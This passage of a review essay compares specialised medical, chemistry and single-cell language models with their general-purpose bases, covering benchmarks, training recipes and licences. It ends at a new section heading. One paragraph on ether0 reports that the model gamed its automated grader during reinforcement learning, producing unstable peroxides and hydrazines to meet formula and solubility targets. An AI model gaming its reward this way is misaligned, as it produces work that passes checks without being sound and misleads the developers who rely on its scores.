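*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, added questions about real clinical notes and three more models from the Med42 family. It tested these models only on the clinical-note questions, because their developers had already trained them on the exam-style questions. Each case in the table is one pair of models on one set of questions, with three solved examples in the prompt.

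| Questions | Medical models | Medical model better | Tie | Base model better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam-style and research questions | 7 | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | 10 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

On exam-style questions, the base model did at least as well as the medical model in 88% of cases. Only BioMistral, built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, consistently beat its base, and both models scored fairly poorly. The clinical-note tasks are closer to hospital work. They include deciding from a patient's record whether the patient has asthma, and working out what an abbreviation stands for. The medical models won more often on these tasks than on the exam questions, but they lost more than half the time. Most had been trained on published papers, whose language is very different from that of hurried notes full of jargon and grammatical errors.

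The simplest explanation for the ties is that the base models had already learned much of the medicine. Research abstracts and many papers are freely available online, and developers of general models rarely disclose their training text. As Jeong and colleagues point out, the base model may already have been trained on the papers that a medical developer later added. If so, much of the apparent specialised ability in these medical models was already in the base models. A hospital could get about the same exam performance from plain Llama, and a regulator could not tell the medical model from its base by testing medical knowledge.

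Medical training could still have helped in ways the tests missed. A tie means only that the test could not detect a difference, and all the questions had fixed answers, so a model that had become better at explaining a diagnosis would not have scored higher. Where the medical models did worse, they may have lost general skills, such as reading a long document, but the study can't confirm this because Jeong and colleagues didn't test subjects outside medicine.

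In a second experiment, they trained each medical model and its base on the practice questions for every test. The medical models then scored higher than their bases on exam-style questions, by 1.6% on average, but not on clinical notes. Meditron's developers, Chen and colleagues, found a similar gain after the same kind of training, 1.8 points over Llama 2 at 70 billion parameters. The two teams' measured gains are closer than their conclusions suggest.

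### Newer models and MedGemma

Researchers have since repeated the comparison on newer base models, with mixed results. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised medical scores in most cases for Alibaba's Qwen3 family of general-purpose models. The average score of the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 74.7% to 81.0%, a much larger gain than Jeong and colleagues found. The tests again consisted of exam-style and research questions.

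*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compares 61 models on medical tasks, including MedGemma, Google's medical version of its general-purpose Gemma 3. Its main measure is a win rate, a weighted average of how often a model outscores the others. On tasks with checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma had a win rate of 0.378, compared with 0.321 for Gemma 3 of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, medical training raised the rate from 0.461 to 0.502. The gains held on most of the tests, and Warner and colleagues conclude that adapting models to medicine can be quite useful.

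Their other pairs are less clear. They report a gain from 0.517 to 0.552 for AntAngelMed over its base, Ling Flash 2.0, but their table of scores gives 0.487 and 0.489, which is almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 beat its base by 0.05, but it reasons at length before answering and its base does not, so medical training may not be the cause. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its base on checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly better on open-ended ones, such as answering a patient's question in full (0.568 against 0.516). Jeong and colleagues had left out open-ended tasks, so they could not have found such a gain.

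Most of the top scores in *Medmarks* went to general-purpose models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led on checkable tasks with 0.663, and GPT-5.2 led on open-ended ones with 0.639. Both scored well above MedGemma, but they cost much more and users cannot download them.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces MR-Bench, a set of tasks drawn from real patients' clinical records. The smaller MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, does much better than its base on MedQA but worse on MR-Bench, as do several other medical models. Among open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B had the highest average, 43.6%. The study suggests that medical training data, which come largely from exams or other AI models, may not prepare a model for the complexity of real records. Jeong and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the older Llama versions, where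 practice gave the medical models an advantage on exams but not on clinical notes.

*MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) introduced Google's MedGemma, and *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues, 2026) described an update. On *Medmarks*, a text-only benchmark, MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.376, almost the same as the first version. That is not surprising, since Google presented the update as an advance in interpreting medical images. MedGemma 2 appeared after both *Medmarks* and MR-Bench.

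Neither benchmark tests anything outside medicine, so they can't show how much of Gemma 3's general ability MedGemma retained. In *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues did find a hint that medical models as a group had lost some general ability. These models ignored instructions about answer format more often than other models did, even when their answers were right. The scoring program therefore accepts either the letter of an option or its full text, which makes the medical scores fairer but hides this small loss.

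### Why developers want to keep general ability

A medical model is hard to use if it lacks the general skill of following instructions. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* describes an attempt to build an assistant for writing up therapy sessions with children. Its developers continued pretraining on therapists' notes, and the models began to ignore instructions. They suspect the cause was a lack of variety in the training text, which contained no requests.

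Other developers give broader reasons. Wu and colleagues argue that a model trained only on medical text may be worse at reasoning and understanding context. Patients describe their symptoms in everyday language and mention their jobs, meals and families, so a medical assistant has to understand more than medicine. The makers of Aloe, a family of open healthcare models, fine-tuned them on 1.2 million medical instructions and another 420,000 that language models helped produce. According to *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, they also included general data to keep the models proficient in ordinary language.

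A model can even be fine-tuned on more replay data than medical data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on 17% medical and 83% general data. The researchers reconstructed a substitute for the instructions on which Meta had trained the model, rather than using the originals. With this substitute, the model scored higher on average on general tests than with the other general datasets they tried in the same proportion.

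The developers made these choices to get a better medical model, and the choices also make the model less narrow. A rule requiring medical AI to have little general ability would therefore penalise a method developers use to make it reliable.

### Licences and stated purposes

Many of these models have formal restrictions on access or use. The weights of Me-LLaMA are available only to people who complete a health data use agreement on PhysioNet, a site for sharing medical research data. A similar agreement covers the hospital notes used to train the model, so the restriction is probably meant to protect patients' records. Some of Me-LLaMA's instruction data also cannot be used commercially.

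Meditron's developers released its weights openly with a safety advisory. They recommend against using it in medical applications without further adaptation and testing, including randomised trials in real medical settings.

Access conditions like these determine who may use a model and for what, but they don't change its weights, so they don't affect its general ability. Me-LLaMA, for example, has the strictest conditions of the three Llama-based families, but its larger version scored higher on MMLU than the general-purpose Llama 2.

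Downloadable weights also make a stated purpose hard to enforce. A hospital that signs an agreement can run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot see or block requests. If an employee asks about contract law, the model will still answer, even though the question may break the terms of use. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune them for another purpose. A licence can forbid this and give the developer grounds to sue, but it cannot technically prevent it.

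## Chemistry models: from Llama fine-tunes to ether0

Fine-tuning has added more in chemistry than in medicine. Llama 2 can discuss chemistry in English, but without further training it scored 0% at predicting reaction products. Fine-tuning greatly raised scores on such tasks. It also produced ether0, a chemistry model that its developers say cannot hold a conversation.

### Molecules as text

Most chemistry models read and write molecules in SMILES, the notation in TxGemma's prompts. In SMILES, aspirin is

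`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`

The first two letters are carbon atoms bonded to each other. Parentheses enclose a side branch, here an oxygen double-bonded to the second carbon. The main chain continues with another oxygen and then six carbons, written in lower case because they form an aromatic ring like the one in benzene. The two 1s mark where the ring closes. The last part, C(=O)O, is the acid group. SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms because a program can work them out from the number of bonds each atom forms.

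The model processes this string as tokens, like any other text, without a drawing of the molecule. Two atoms that are neighbours in a ring may be far apart in the string. To write a valid molecule, the model has to close every ring and branch it opens and give each atom a possible number of bonds. Familiar letters can also mean something different in chemistry. *Developing ChemDFM as a Large Language Foundation Model for Chemistry* (2024) points out that CO in chemistry is carbon monoxide, not Colorado. CO has that meaning as a chemical formula, but as a complete SMILES string it is methanol.

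One molecule can also have many SMILES strings. A chemist could equally write aspirin as `O=C(O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, starting from the other end. Software can convert all the variants to one standard form. In *LlaSMol*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on standardised strings predicted exactly the right product for 63.3% of reactions, compared with 53.7% for a copy trained on unstandardised ones. They also tried SELFIES, a rival notation designed so that every string represents a valid molecule. The predicted products were then always valid, but only 40.4% were right. Yu and colleagues suspect that SELFIES strings are harder to learn because they are longer.

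### One dataset, four base models

The same study is close to a controlled test of how much the base model matters. Yu and colleagues assembled 3.3 million requests and answers for 14 chemistry tasks and used them to fine-tune four models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 and Mistral are general-purpose models. Code Llama is Llama 2 with extra training on computer code, and Galactica is a model for scientific text whose pretraining already included chemistry. All four received the same LoRA training, with three passes through the data. Mistral's adapter had 41.9 million parameters, or 0.58% of the total.

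The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2, Code Llama and Mistral scored zero on all five tasks. Galactica scored 9.7% on the first and zero on the rest.

| Task | Llama 2 | Code Llama | Galactica | Mistral | Best specialist model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical name to SMILES | 46.6 | 49.9 | 58.7 | 70.1 | 73.5 |
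| SMILES to chemical name | 12.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 29.0 | 56.5 |
| Description to molecule | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 31.7 |
| Product of a reaction | 47.1 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 78.7 |
| Starting materials for a product | 22.5 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 32.9 | 47.0 |

The version built on Mistral got 1.5 times as many names right as the one built on Llama 2, and three times as many molecules from descriptions, with the same data and training and nearly the same size. Yu and colleagues suggest that Code Llama beat Llama 2 because programming languages resemble SMILES, and that Galactica did because of its scientific pretraining. Yet Mistral, a general-purpose model, beat both. The four base models differ in too many ways to show which property of Mistral was responsible, but scientific pretraining was evidently not the most important factor.

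Testing the bases beforehand would not have picked out Mistral. On yes-or-no questions about whether a molecule blocks HIV from replicating, Mistral scored 7.1% before fine-tuning, while the other three scored over 90%. Random guessing would score about 50%, but a model that usually answers "yes" would score about as low as Mistral did if nearly all the right answers are "no". After fine-tuning, all four scored exactly 96.7%, the same as Galactica before fine-tuning, so they may have been giving the more common answer almost every time. A test like this can't show a difference between bases even if there is one.

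The choice of data mattered more than the choice of base model. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral on Mol-Instructions, an older set of 1.3 million chemistry instructions, and it correctly predicted only 3.9% of reaction products. Changing the dataset made a difference of 59 percentage points, while the best and worst base models differed by 16.

The model trained on the older data also scored 0.0% on yes-or-no questions about the blood-brain barrier, a task those data did not cover. Mistral had scored 40.6% on these questions before fine-tuning. Giving the same answer every time would have gotten some of them right, so the model had probably stopped answering yes or no. Fine-tuning on some chemistry tasks had apparently made it unusable for another chemistry task.

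The best LlaSMol model trailed the specialist models on most tasks, beating them on only two, by 0.7 points each. Yu and colleagues did not study their models' abilities beyond the training tasks, noting that a meaningful test is hard to design, so it is unknown how much general ability the models still have. Removing the LoRA adapter restores all of the base model's general ability.

### ChemDFM and general dialogue

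A team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built ChemDFM as a research assistant that chemists could talk to. They argued that earlier chemistry models, trained on fixed lists of tasks, had lost the ability to handle new tasks or converse freely. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, which Wu and colleagues had also used for PMC-LLaMA.

ChemDFM's developers continued pretraining the model on 34 billion tokens from 3.9 million chemistry papers and 49 million tokens from textbooks, along with general text such as Wikipedia and computer code. They then instruction-tuned it on 2.7 million chemistry examples and about twice as much general data. The proportion of general data was nearly the same as in TxGemma's Chat version, but ChemDFM's developers changed all the weights.

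*Developing ChemDFM as a Large Language Foundation Model for Chemistry* reports that the model beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on most tasks, based on samples of 100 questions per task. ChemDFM wrote the right molecule from a description 45% of the time, compared with 17.4% for GPT-4, and predicted the right reaction product 49% of the time, compared with 23%. GPT-4 was better at choosing the best ingredient for a reaction from a list, scoring 45.3% to ChemDFM's 23.7%. ChemDFM often wrote a new molecule instead of copying one from the list. The developers did not test the original LLaMA on the same questions, so fine-tuning may not be the cause of this failure to follow instructions.

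The evidence that ChemDFM can hold a dialogue consists of sample conversations. In one, a chemist wants to oxidise only one of two similar groups in a molecule. ChemDFM's first suggestion would have oxidised both. When the chemist objected, the model acknowledged the mistake and proposed either milder conditions or a protecting group, which temporarily caps the part that should not react. The chemist chose the protecting group, and ChemDFM recommended a specific one with reaction conditions. The model could evidently follow a conversation over several turns and revise its answer, which TxGemma's Predict version could not reliably do. But all the samples were about chemistry, so they are not evidence about other fields.

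MMLU would be a doubtful way to fill that gap because ChemDFM's instruction data include MMLU questions, listed under the name HendrycksTest. A good score could partly reflect training on those questions.

### How FutureHouse trained ether0

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, took almost the opposite approach with ether0. It started from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, a general-purpose chat model with 24 billion parameters that Mistral released in early 2025. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team skipped continued pretraining on chemistry papers and relied mostly on reinforcement learning. According to FutureHouse's announcement, *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), general models already had a lot of chemical knowledge but were bad at working with molecules, even at counting the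 oxygen atoms in one. FutureHouse reasoned that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to use what they knew.

Narayanan and colleagues divided the training set's 640,730 problems into 375 tasks. (The version of the paper for the NeurIPS conference gives a total of 577,790 problems.) The answer is always a molecule or a reaction. Some problems require a molecule with a given formula and certain groups of atoms, and others require a small change that makes a molecule dissolve better in water. About 16,000 are multiple-choice questions on properties such as toxicity and smell, with molecules as the options.

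A program has to be able to grade every answer. For a formula, it counts atoms. For solubility, it uses another machine-learning model's estimate, because nobody can measure a newly invented molecule during training. For retrosynthesis, it checks that all the starting materials are on sale and that a second model predicts they will react to give the target. A "correct" answer on the last two tasks therefore depends on a model's prediction, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory result.

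The model also satisfied the marking program with bad chemistry. It added peroxides, which are often unstable, to reach the required number of oxygen atoms, and hydrazines to raise solubility. Narayanan and colleagues therefore added a plausibility check that rejects any molecule containing a ring or small group of atoms not found in their collection of known compounds.

Training began with 14,021 worked examples for the model to imitate. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, wrote them, and Mistral shortened them. Many had wrong answers because R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. This was acceptable because the examples were only meant to show the model how to reason at length and then answer in SMILES.

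Narayanan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make seven specialist versions, each for one task or a few related ones. For every problem, the model wrote a group of four or six answers. The program gave each one a reward r, normally 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 for anything else, and compared it with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

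If one answer in four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets A = 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns almost nothing. Up to 90% of a batch could be wasted this way, so Narayanan and colleagues kept a pool of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it.

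They collected 186,010 correct answers from the seven specialists, along with the reasoning behind them, and trained a single model to imitate both. A last round of reinforcement learning covered all the tasks together and took four days on 384 chips. It had 434 steps, each with 768 problems and four answers per problem, or 1.3 million answers in all. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, the total would be 5.5 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Google used to fine-tune TxGemma.

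### Scores against general and specialist models

Narayanan and colleagues tested ether0 on problems they had kept out of its training. On every type of problem that required the model to write its own answer, it scored higher than general-purpose models such as Claude and OpenAI's o1, and higher than ChemDFM and TxGemma. It also beat four chemistry experts, three with doctorates and one doctoral student, who could use drawing software but could not look anything up. On multiple-choice questions, it scored about the same as o1 (50.1% versus 52.2%). With one solved example in the prompt, it outscored all the general-purpose models in the comparison.

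The general models were at some disadvantage. ether0 had trained on the same types of problem hundreds of thousands of times. It had also learned to satisfy the plausibility check, which still applied during testing and which the other models had never encountered. Narayanan and colleagues call the check relatively conservative, since it rejects anything unlike the known compounds in their collection, so some of the general models' rejected answers may have been reasonable chemistry.

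Comparing ether0 with Molecular Transformer, a specialist model that predicts reaction products, shows more directly what a general base contributes. The published Molecular Transformer, trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1% on FutureHouse's test, while ether0 scored 70% after training on only 46,000. This comparison favours ether0, because its training reactions came from the same database as the test and Molecular Transformer's did not. But when Narayanan and colleagues retrained Molecular Transformer from scratch on about 60,000 of their own reactions, it never reached 30%, and ether0 did as well with a tenth of those data. ether0's head start must have come from something other than the reactions, most likely Mistral's pretraining and the reasoning examples from R1.

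All the general models in these tests date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Their makers have since released several newer generations, so the scores don't show whether ether0 would still beat a current general model. Such comparisons can go out of date quickly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which covers 25 language models in materials science, found that the performance of OpenAI's GPT models on its tasks varied by 9 to 43% over 18 months.

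### Examples in place of training

A laboratory can also give a general model solved examples with each question instead of fine-tuning it. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026) compares this approach with specialised models on 22 tasks in materials science, with mixed results. On formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements, a language model alone made errors 20 times as large as the specialised model's. The best method of supplying examples cut this to about seven times. On identifying a crystal's space group, its type of symmetry, the language model was right 14.6% of the time alone and up to 68.8% with examples, compared with 39.6% for the specialised model.

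When examples in the prompt are enough, a general model can do the scientific work without being made narrower, and it keeps all its other abilities. A rule that classified models by their training would not count it as specialised. Specialised training still had a large advantage for precise numerical predictions such as formation energy.

### What ether0 lost

Narayanan and colleagues write that the intensive reinforcement learning removed Mistral's general ability to follow instructions and chat, including over several turns. The documentation for the downloadable model, *ether0*, warns that it is not a general-purpose chat model. Mistral could also call outside tools such as a search engine, but ether0's training did not include tool use, and its developers leave combining the two to future work.

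Some of ether0's weaknesses are within chemistry. In the announcement, Narayanan and colleagues say that the model does poorly on ChemBench, a standardised chemistry test, and struggles to recall common names. According to *ether0*, another copy of the documentation, it often confuses lysine with glutamic acid when a question uses their names, but should reason correctly about both when given their SMILES strings. Neither source includes the Mistral base model's results on such questions, so the base model may already have had these weaknesses.

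ether0 may have lost its ability to converse partly because it went through two rounds of imitation training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of training caused forgetting, while reinforcement learning on chemistry questions hardly affected a model's other abilities. ether0's reinforcement learning penalized drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, but in the final round that copy had already been fine-tuned for chemistry, so the penalty did little to keep ether0 close to the original Mistral. The rewards also discouraged conversation, because any reply outside the required format earned zero, however sensible.

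The model's reasoning also began to mix languages and include invented words, such as "reductamol". When Narayanan and colleagues filtered Arabic characters out of the training examples, the model started using Cyrillic ones, so they had to filter out other scripts as well. The longer they trained the model, the stranger its reasoning became, and some chemists found it too alien to be useful.

The effect of the chemistry training on safety behaviour is harder to assess. After the chemistry stages, FutureHouse trained ether0 to refuse requests for compounds on the two strictest lists of the international chemical weapons treaty, as well as some other malicious questions. FutureHouse reports that the model now generally declines to design such molecules. Mistral's developers may have already trained it to refuse some harmful requests, but FutureHouse does not report how often the model refused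 before and after the chemistry training. The need for extra training could mean that ether0 had stopped refusing such requests, or that Mistral had never learned to recognise dangerous molecules written in SMILES.

According to its developers, ether0 is narrow in observed behaviour as well as in purpose. But it still uses a good deal of general language ability. Gemini had reworded three-quarters of the problems in the final round, adding irrelevant details to some, and ether0 had to work out the task in each one. It also reasons mostly in English before it answers. When Narayanan and colleagues trained a version without the written reasoning, it did worse on most tasks, so some of the language ability inherited from Mistral seems to help with the chemistry.

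It is unknown how much else ether0 retains, because Narayanan and colleagues report no scores for it on MMLU, programming or any other general test. Its knowledge of law and history may have faded, or may be largely intact in a model that has learned to answer everything with a molecule. MMLU could help distinguish these possibilities, since it does not require the model to converse. A short round of general instruction tuning would show whether the ability to converse returns, but FutureHouse does not report trying this either. Without these tests, the difficulty of using ether0 outside chemistry is weak evidence that it lacks ability there.

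## C2S-Scale: a language model trained to read cells

TxGemma and ether0 use SMILES, a text notation for molecules that chemists had before language models. Cells had no such notation, so David van Dijk's laboratory at Yale devised one, called Cell2Sentence. The laboratory worked with Google to turn general language models into C2S-Scale, a family of models for analysing single cells. The largest is best known for a prediction about a cancer drug that held up in laboratory experiments.

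### From gene activity to a sentence

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, but different kinds of cell use different ones. A cell that is using a gene makes RNA copies of it, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies one cell at a time. These counts show what each cell is doing at a given moment (van Dijk and Perozzi, *Teaching machines the language of biology*, 2025). The result for each cell is a long list of numbers, one for each gene.

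Cell2Sentence sorts the genes from most to least active and writes out their names in that order. Here is a toy cell with five genes and invented values:

| Gene | Activity |
| --- | --- |
| CD3E | 6 |
| MALAT1 | 95 |
| MS4A1 | 0 |
| B2M | 48 |
| ACTB | 21 |

Its "cell sentence" is

`MALAT1 B2M ACTB CD3E`

The sentence omits MS4A1 because the cell is not using it. In training, a sentence like this might come with a request to name the cell type. The answer would be "T cell", since CD3E is typical of T cells and MS4A1 is typical of B cells, another kind of immune cell. The request can also be for a T cell, with a list of genes as the answer. In both cases the model learns by predicting the next token, as it did with ordinary text.

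The sentence records the order of the genes but not their exact activity levels. If B2M's activity were 90 instead of 48, the toy sentence would be the same. In real cells, which have hundreds of active genes, the order preserves most of the information. *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reports that a straight line fitted between a gene's rank and its activity, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 85% of the variation.

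The method needs no new vocabulary, because the language model splits gene names into fragments, as it does other unfamiliar words. Rizvi and colleagues see this as an advantage because a model whose pretraining text discussed CD3E can, in principle, apply what it learned when the name appears in a cell sentence.

### Training and model size

C2S-Scale comes in five sizes. The two smallest, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, are built on Pythia, a family of general language models made for research. The other three, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, are built on Gemma 2, which is also the base of TxGemma.

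Rizvi and colleagues assembled more than 50 million human and mouse cells from public collections, along with their labels and the abstracts of related papers. They turned these into 150 million training examples for tasks such as naming a cell's type or tissue, generating a cell from a description, and writing an abstract for a set of cells. They call this stage pretraining, although it starts from models that had already learned ordinary language. vandijklab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card* calls it instruction fine-tuning and gives the number of cells as over 57 million. The corpus as described contained no general text, so they apparently did not use replay.

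The training compute is hard to estimate. Rizvi and colleagues report a corpus of over a billion tokens, but 50 million cells with only 200 genes each would come to 10 billion gene names. Even if all 150 million examples had filled the model's limit of 8,192 tokens, one pass would be 1.2 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what Google used to pretrain the largest Gemma 2.

Larger models did better at identifying cell types and tissues and at generating realistic cells, both when Rizvi and colleagues trained all the weights and when they used LoRA. But Gemma 2 was also pretrained on far more text than Pythia, and the larger Gemma 2 models on more than the smaller ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better language pretraining, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of size.

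C2S-Scale was competitive with scGPT and Geneformer, two specialist models for single-cell data, at identifying cell types. It beat general models, including GPT-4o, at describing groups of cells in words, but that test favoured C2S-Scale because it had been trained on captions that GPT-4o wrote for the same task. The small Pythia-based Cell2Sentence models did poorly on *CellVerse* (2025), a set of questions about single-cell data, and gave made-up answers on every type of task. General models also did poorly on it.

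### The silmitasertib prediction

In antigen presentation, cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, which lets the immune system recognise and attack cancerous cells. Many tumours do too little of this and go unnoticed. Interferon, a protein that cells use as an immune signal, can increase antigen presentation, but a tumour may contain too little interferon to have much effect.

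*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for a drug that would amplify an existing immune signal by boosting antigen presentation only where some interferon was already present.

C2S-Scale can simulate a treatment because it was trained on cells measured before and after treatment. Given the sentence of an untreated cell and the name of a treatment, it predicts the sentence of the treated cell. B2M, from the toy example, helps display protein fragments. If the predicted sentence were `B2M MALAT1 ACTB CD3E`, B2M would have moved up one place, a sign of more antigen presentation.

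The team simulated over 4,000 drugs in two settings. One used data from patients' tumours, with immune cells present and a low level of interferon. The other used cell lines (cells grown in a laboratory) with no immune surroundings. The team looked for drugs that the 27-billion-parameter model predicted would work only in the first setting. Between 10 and 30% of the hits were already known from the literature. The rest, including silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug that blocks the enzyme CK2, had no known link to the effect. The model predicted that silmitasertib would have a strong effect with interferon and almost none without it.

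The laboratory test used human neuroendocrine cells, which were absent from the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together they raised antigen presentation by roughly 50%. Azizi and Perozzi say that several experiments confirmed the prediction, but they don't give the number of cell lines or repeats. They also don't say whether the 50% is relative to untreated cells or to cells given interferon alone.

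They also report only one drug's result. The success is impressive if silmitasertib was the only candidate they tested, but much less so if they tested twenty and one worked. The finding is also only partly new, since researchers already knew that CK2 helps regulate the immune system. Azizi and Perozzi describe only the specific link between silmitasertib and antigen presentation as new.

Rizvi and colleagues have since added the experiment to their preprint, *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*. Van Dijk has co-founded a company, CellType. According to YesPress' *CellType Is Building a Virtual Human to De-Risk Drug Discovery* (2026), it signed a memorandum of understanding about the drug with Senhwa Biosciences. The agreement shows commercial interest but is not further evidence that the drug combination works. It is unclear whether any independent laboratory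 has repeated the experiment, and an effect on cells in a dish may not carry over to patients.

### A plain average as the competitor

Google itself published a broader test of C2S-Scale's predictions when it released CellGemma in December 2026. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with a simple rule, which predicts that every cell will respond to a treatment with the average change across all the cells measured. Each method's score was the correlation between its predicted changes in gene activity and the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

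By their scores, the 27-billion-parameter C2S-Scale beat the plain average in only 6 of 32 settings. In one test with unfamiliar combinations of drug and cell, it scored 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the average and 0.76 for CellGemma. Rizvi and colleagues reported that C2S-Scale did better than scGPT and two other specialist models on a dataset of immune signals, but the average beat it in three of four settings on that dataset.

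This doesn't refute the silmitasertib result. An average predicts the same response everywhere, so it could never have found a drug that works only when interferon is present. C2S-Scale also did better than the average in both settings based on patients' tumours, though only by 0.24 to 0.23 in one of them. Still, if a model is usually less accurate than an average, one correct prediction could be luck, so it matters more that the number of tested candidates is missing.

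The method has had another success. *New Google open model speeds cancer research* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Google used CellGemma to screen nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs for ways to increase GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can target on tumours. Some of the selected compounds increased GPNMB in thyroid cancer cells and helped the immune cells kill them, although the extra killing was negligible in one of three cell lines.

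### Whether the skill depends on language pretraining

The most direct test of what Gemma 2 contributed to C2S-Scale would be to train the same network on the same cell sentences from random weights and compare the two. No such comparison seems to have been published. The original Cell2Sentence paper reported in 2023 that language pretraining improved results with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. But pretraining helps most when there is little data to fine-tune on, and C2S-Scale was trained on tens of millions of cells, so the advantage could have shrunk or disappeared.

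Other evidence is indirect. In *Embeddings from language models are good learners for single-cell data analysis*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write descriptions, converted these into lists of numbers, and combined the numbers with measurements from cells. This let them group cells and identify their types without training a new model. So general language models contain knowledge useful for reading cells, but the study doesn't show how much of it C2S-Scale uses.

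Language pretraining alone is evidently not enough. According to *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), another group fine-tuned general models of up to 13 billion parameters on cell sentences, but the models still did worse than scGPT at tasks such as identifying cell types. The Cell2Sentence models came much closer to scGPT's performance, but they needed large collections of cells and expensive training in several stages.

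CellGemma is built on a version of Gemma 4 with about 4.5 billion active parameters, a sixth of the size of the largest C2S-Scale, yet it scored higher in all 32 settings. Its developers also gave up the supposed advantage of familiar gene names. According to a summary by 9bow (2026) on the PyTorchKR forum, CellGemma has 19,881 additional tokens, one for each human gene that codes for a protein, so it no longer reads a gene's name as fragments of ordinary text. It learned about the genes from 500 billion tokens of training data, and written summaries of what genes do made up 10% of the data in the first stage. CellGemma differs from C2S-Scale in too many ways for this comparison to show whether familiar gene names help, but a model can apparently read cells well without relying on the names in its pretraining data.

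One could replace every gene name with a meaningless code and fine-tune Gemma 2 again, which would take less compute than training from random weights. If the results stayed the same, the model could not have been using what it learned about the genes from text. Replacing drug names in the same way would test whether the silmitasertib prediction drew on papers about CK2 or only on measurements of cells.

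Whether C2S-Scale needs language pretraining matters for any rule that tries to separate scientific AI from general AI. If it would work as well when trained from random weights, a developer could build the same tool without starting from a general model, and a ban on general models would do little harm to cell biology. If it does need the pretraining, the tool works partly because of the general model.

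### An instrument or a language model

In practice, C2S-Scale can be used solely to label cells. *Astrocyte and Microglial Transcriptional Programs in the Atypical Teratoid/Rhabdoid Tumor Microenvironment*, a study of a childhood brain tumour, used the 27-billion-parameter version to label 516 cell nuclei. For each nucleus, the model received the same request with up to 1,000 gene names and could reply with at most 24 tokens. The model's documentation warns that it may not work well on prompts very unlike those it was trained on.

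But the limit of 24 tokens was a setting in the researchers' software, and other users can change it. C2S-Scale accepts any text and replies in text. Google's *Our new C2S-Scale LLM helps researchers have conversations with cells* presents it as a way to talk to cells, and its examples are plain English questions, such as whether a cell is cancerous. The model also writes abstracts, so it can still write English, at least about biology. On this view, it is a 27-billion-parameter language model that has learned one more skill.

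A general exam such as MMLU would help decide between these two views, but neither Rizvi and colleagues nor the model's documentation appears to report a score. C2S-Scale and TxGemma share the same 27-billion-parameter base, so their MMLU scores would be directly comparable. TxGemma's Predict and Chat versions got very different scores, so the result can depend heavily on the training data. Like Predict, C2S-Scale had no general replay, but it was also trained to write prose, which Predict was not. Its score could plausibly fall between theirs or outside that range. Anyone could run the exam, since the weights are free to download under a licence that allows any use with attribution.

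CellGemma takes in a cell and a treatment and returns a ranked list of genes. According to its documentation, no prompt can make it conversational, so its observed behaviour is narrow. There is no sign that anyone has tested whether Gemma 4's ability to converse can be recovered.

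## GPT-Rosalind: a frontier model specialised for biology

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biology and drug discovery, named after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI built it from its own flagship model and calls it a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. TxGemma, ether0 and C2S-Scale were built from models that anyone can download, which were weaker than the best general-purpose models of their day. GPT-Rosalind is also the clearest case of a scientific model that stays general, because OpenAI describes the second version as comparable to its base model in everything outside biology.

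### Three versions in 2026

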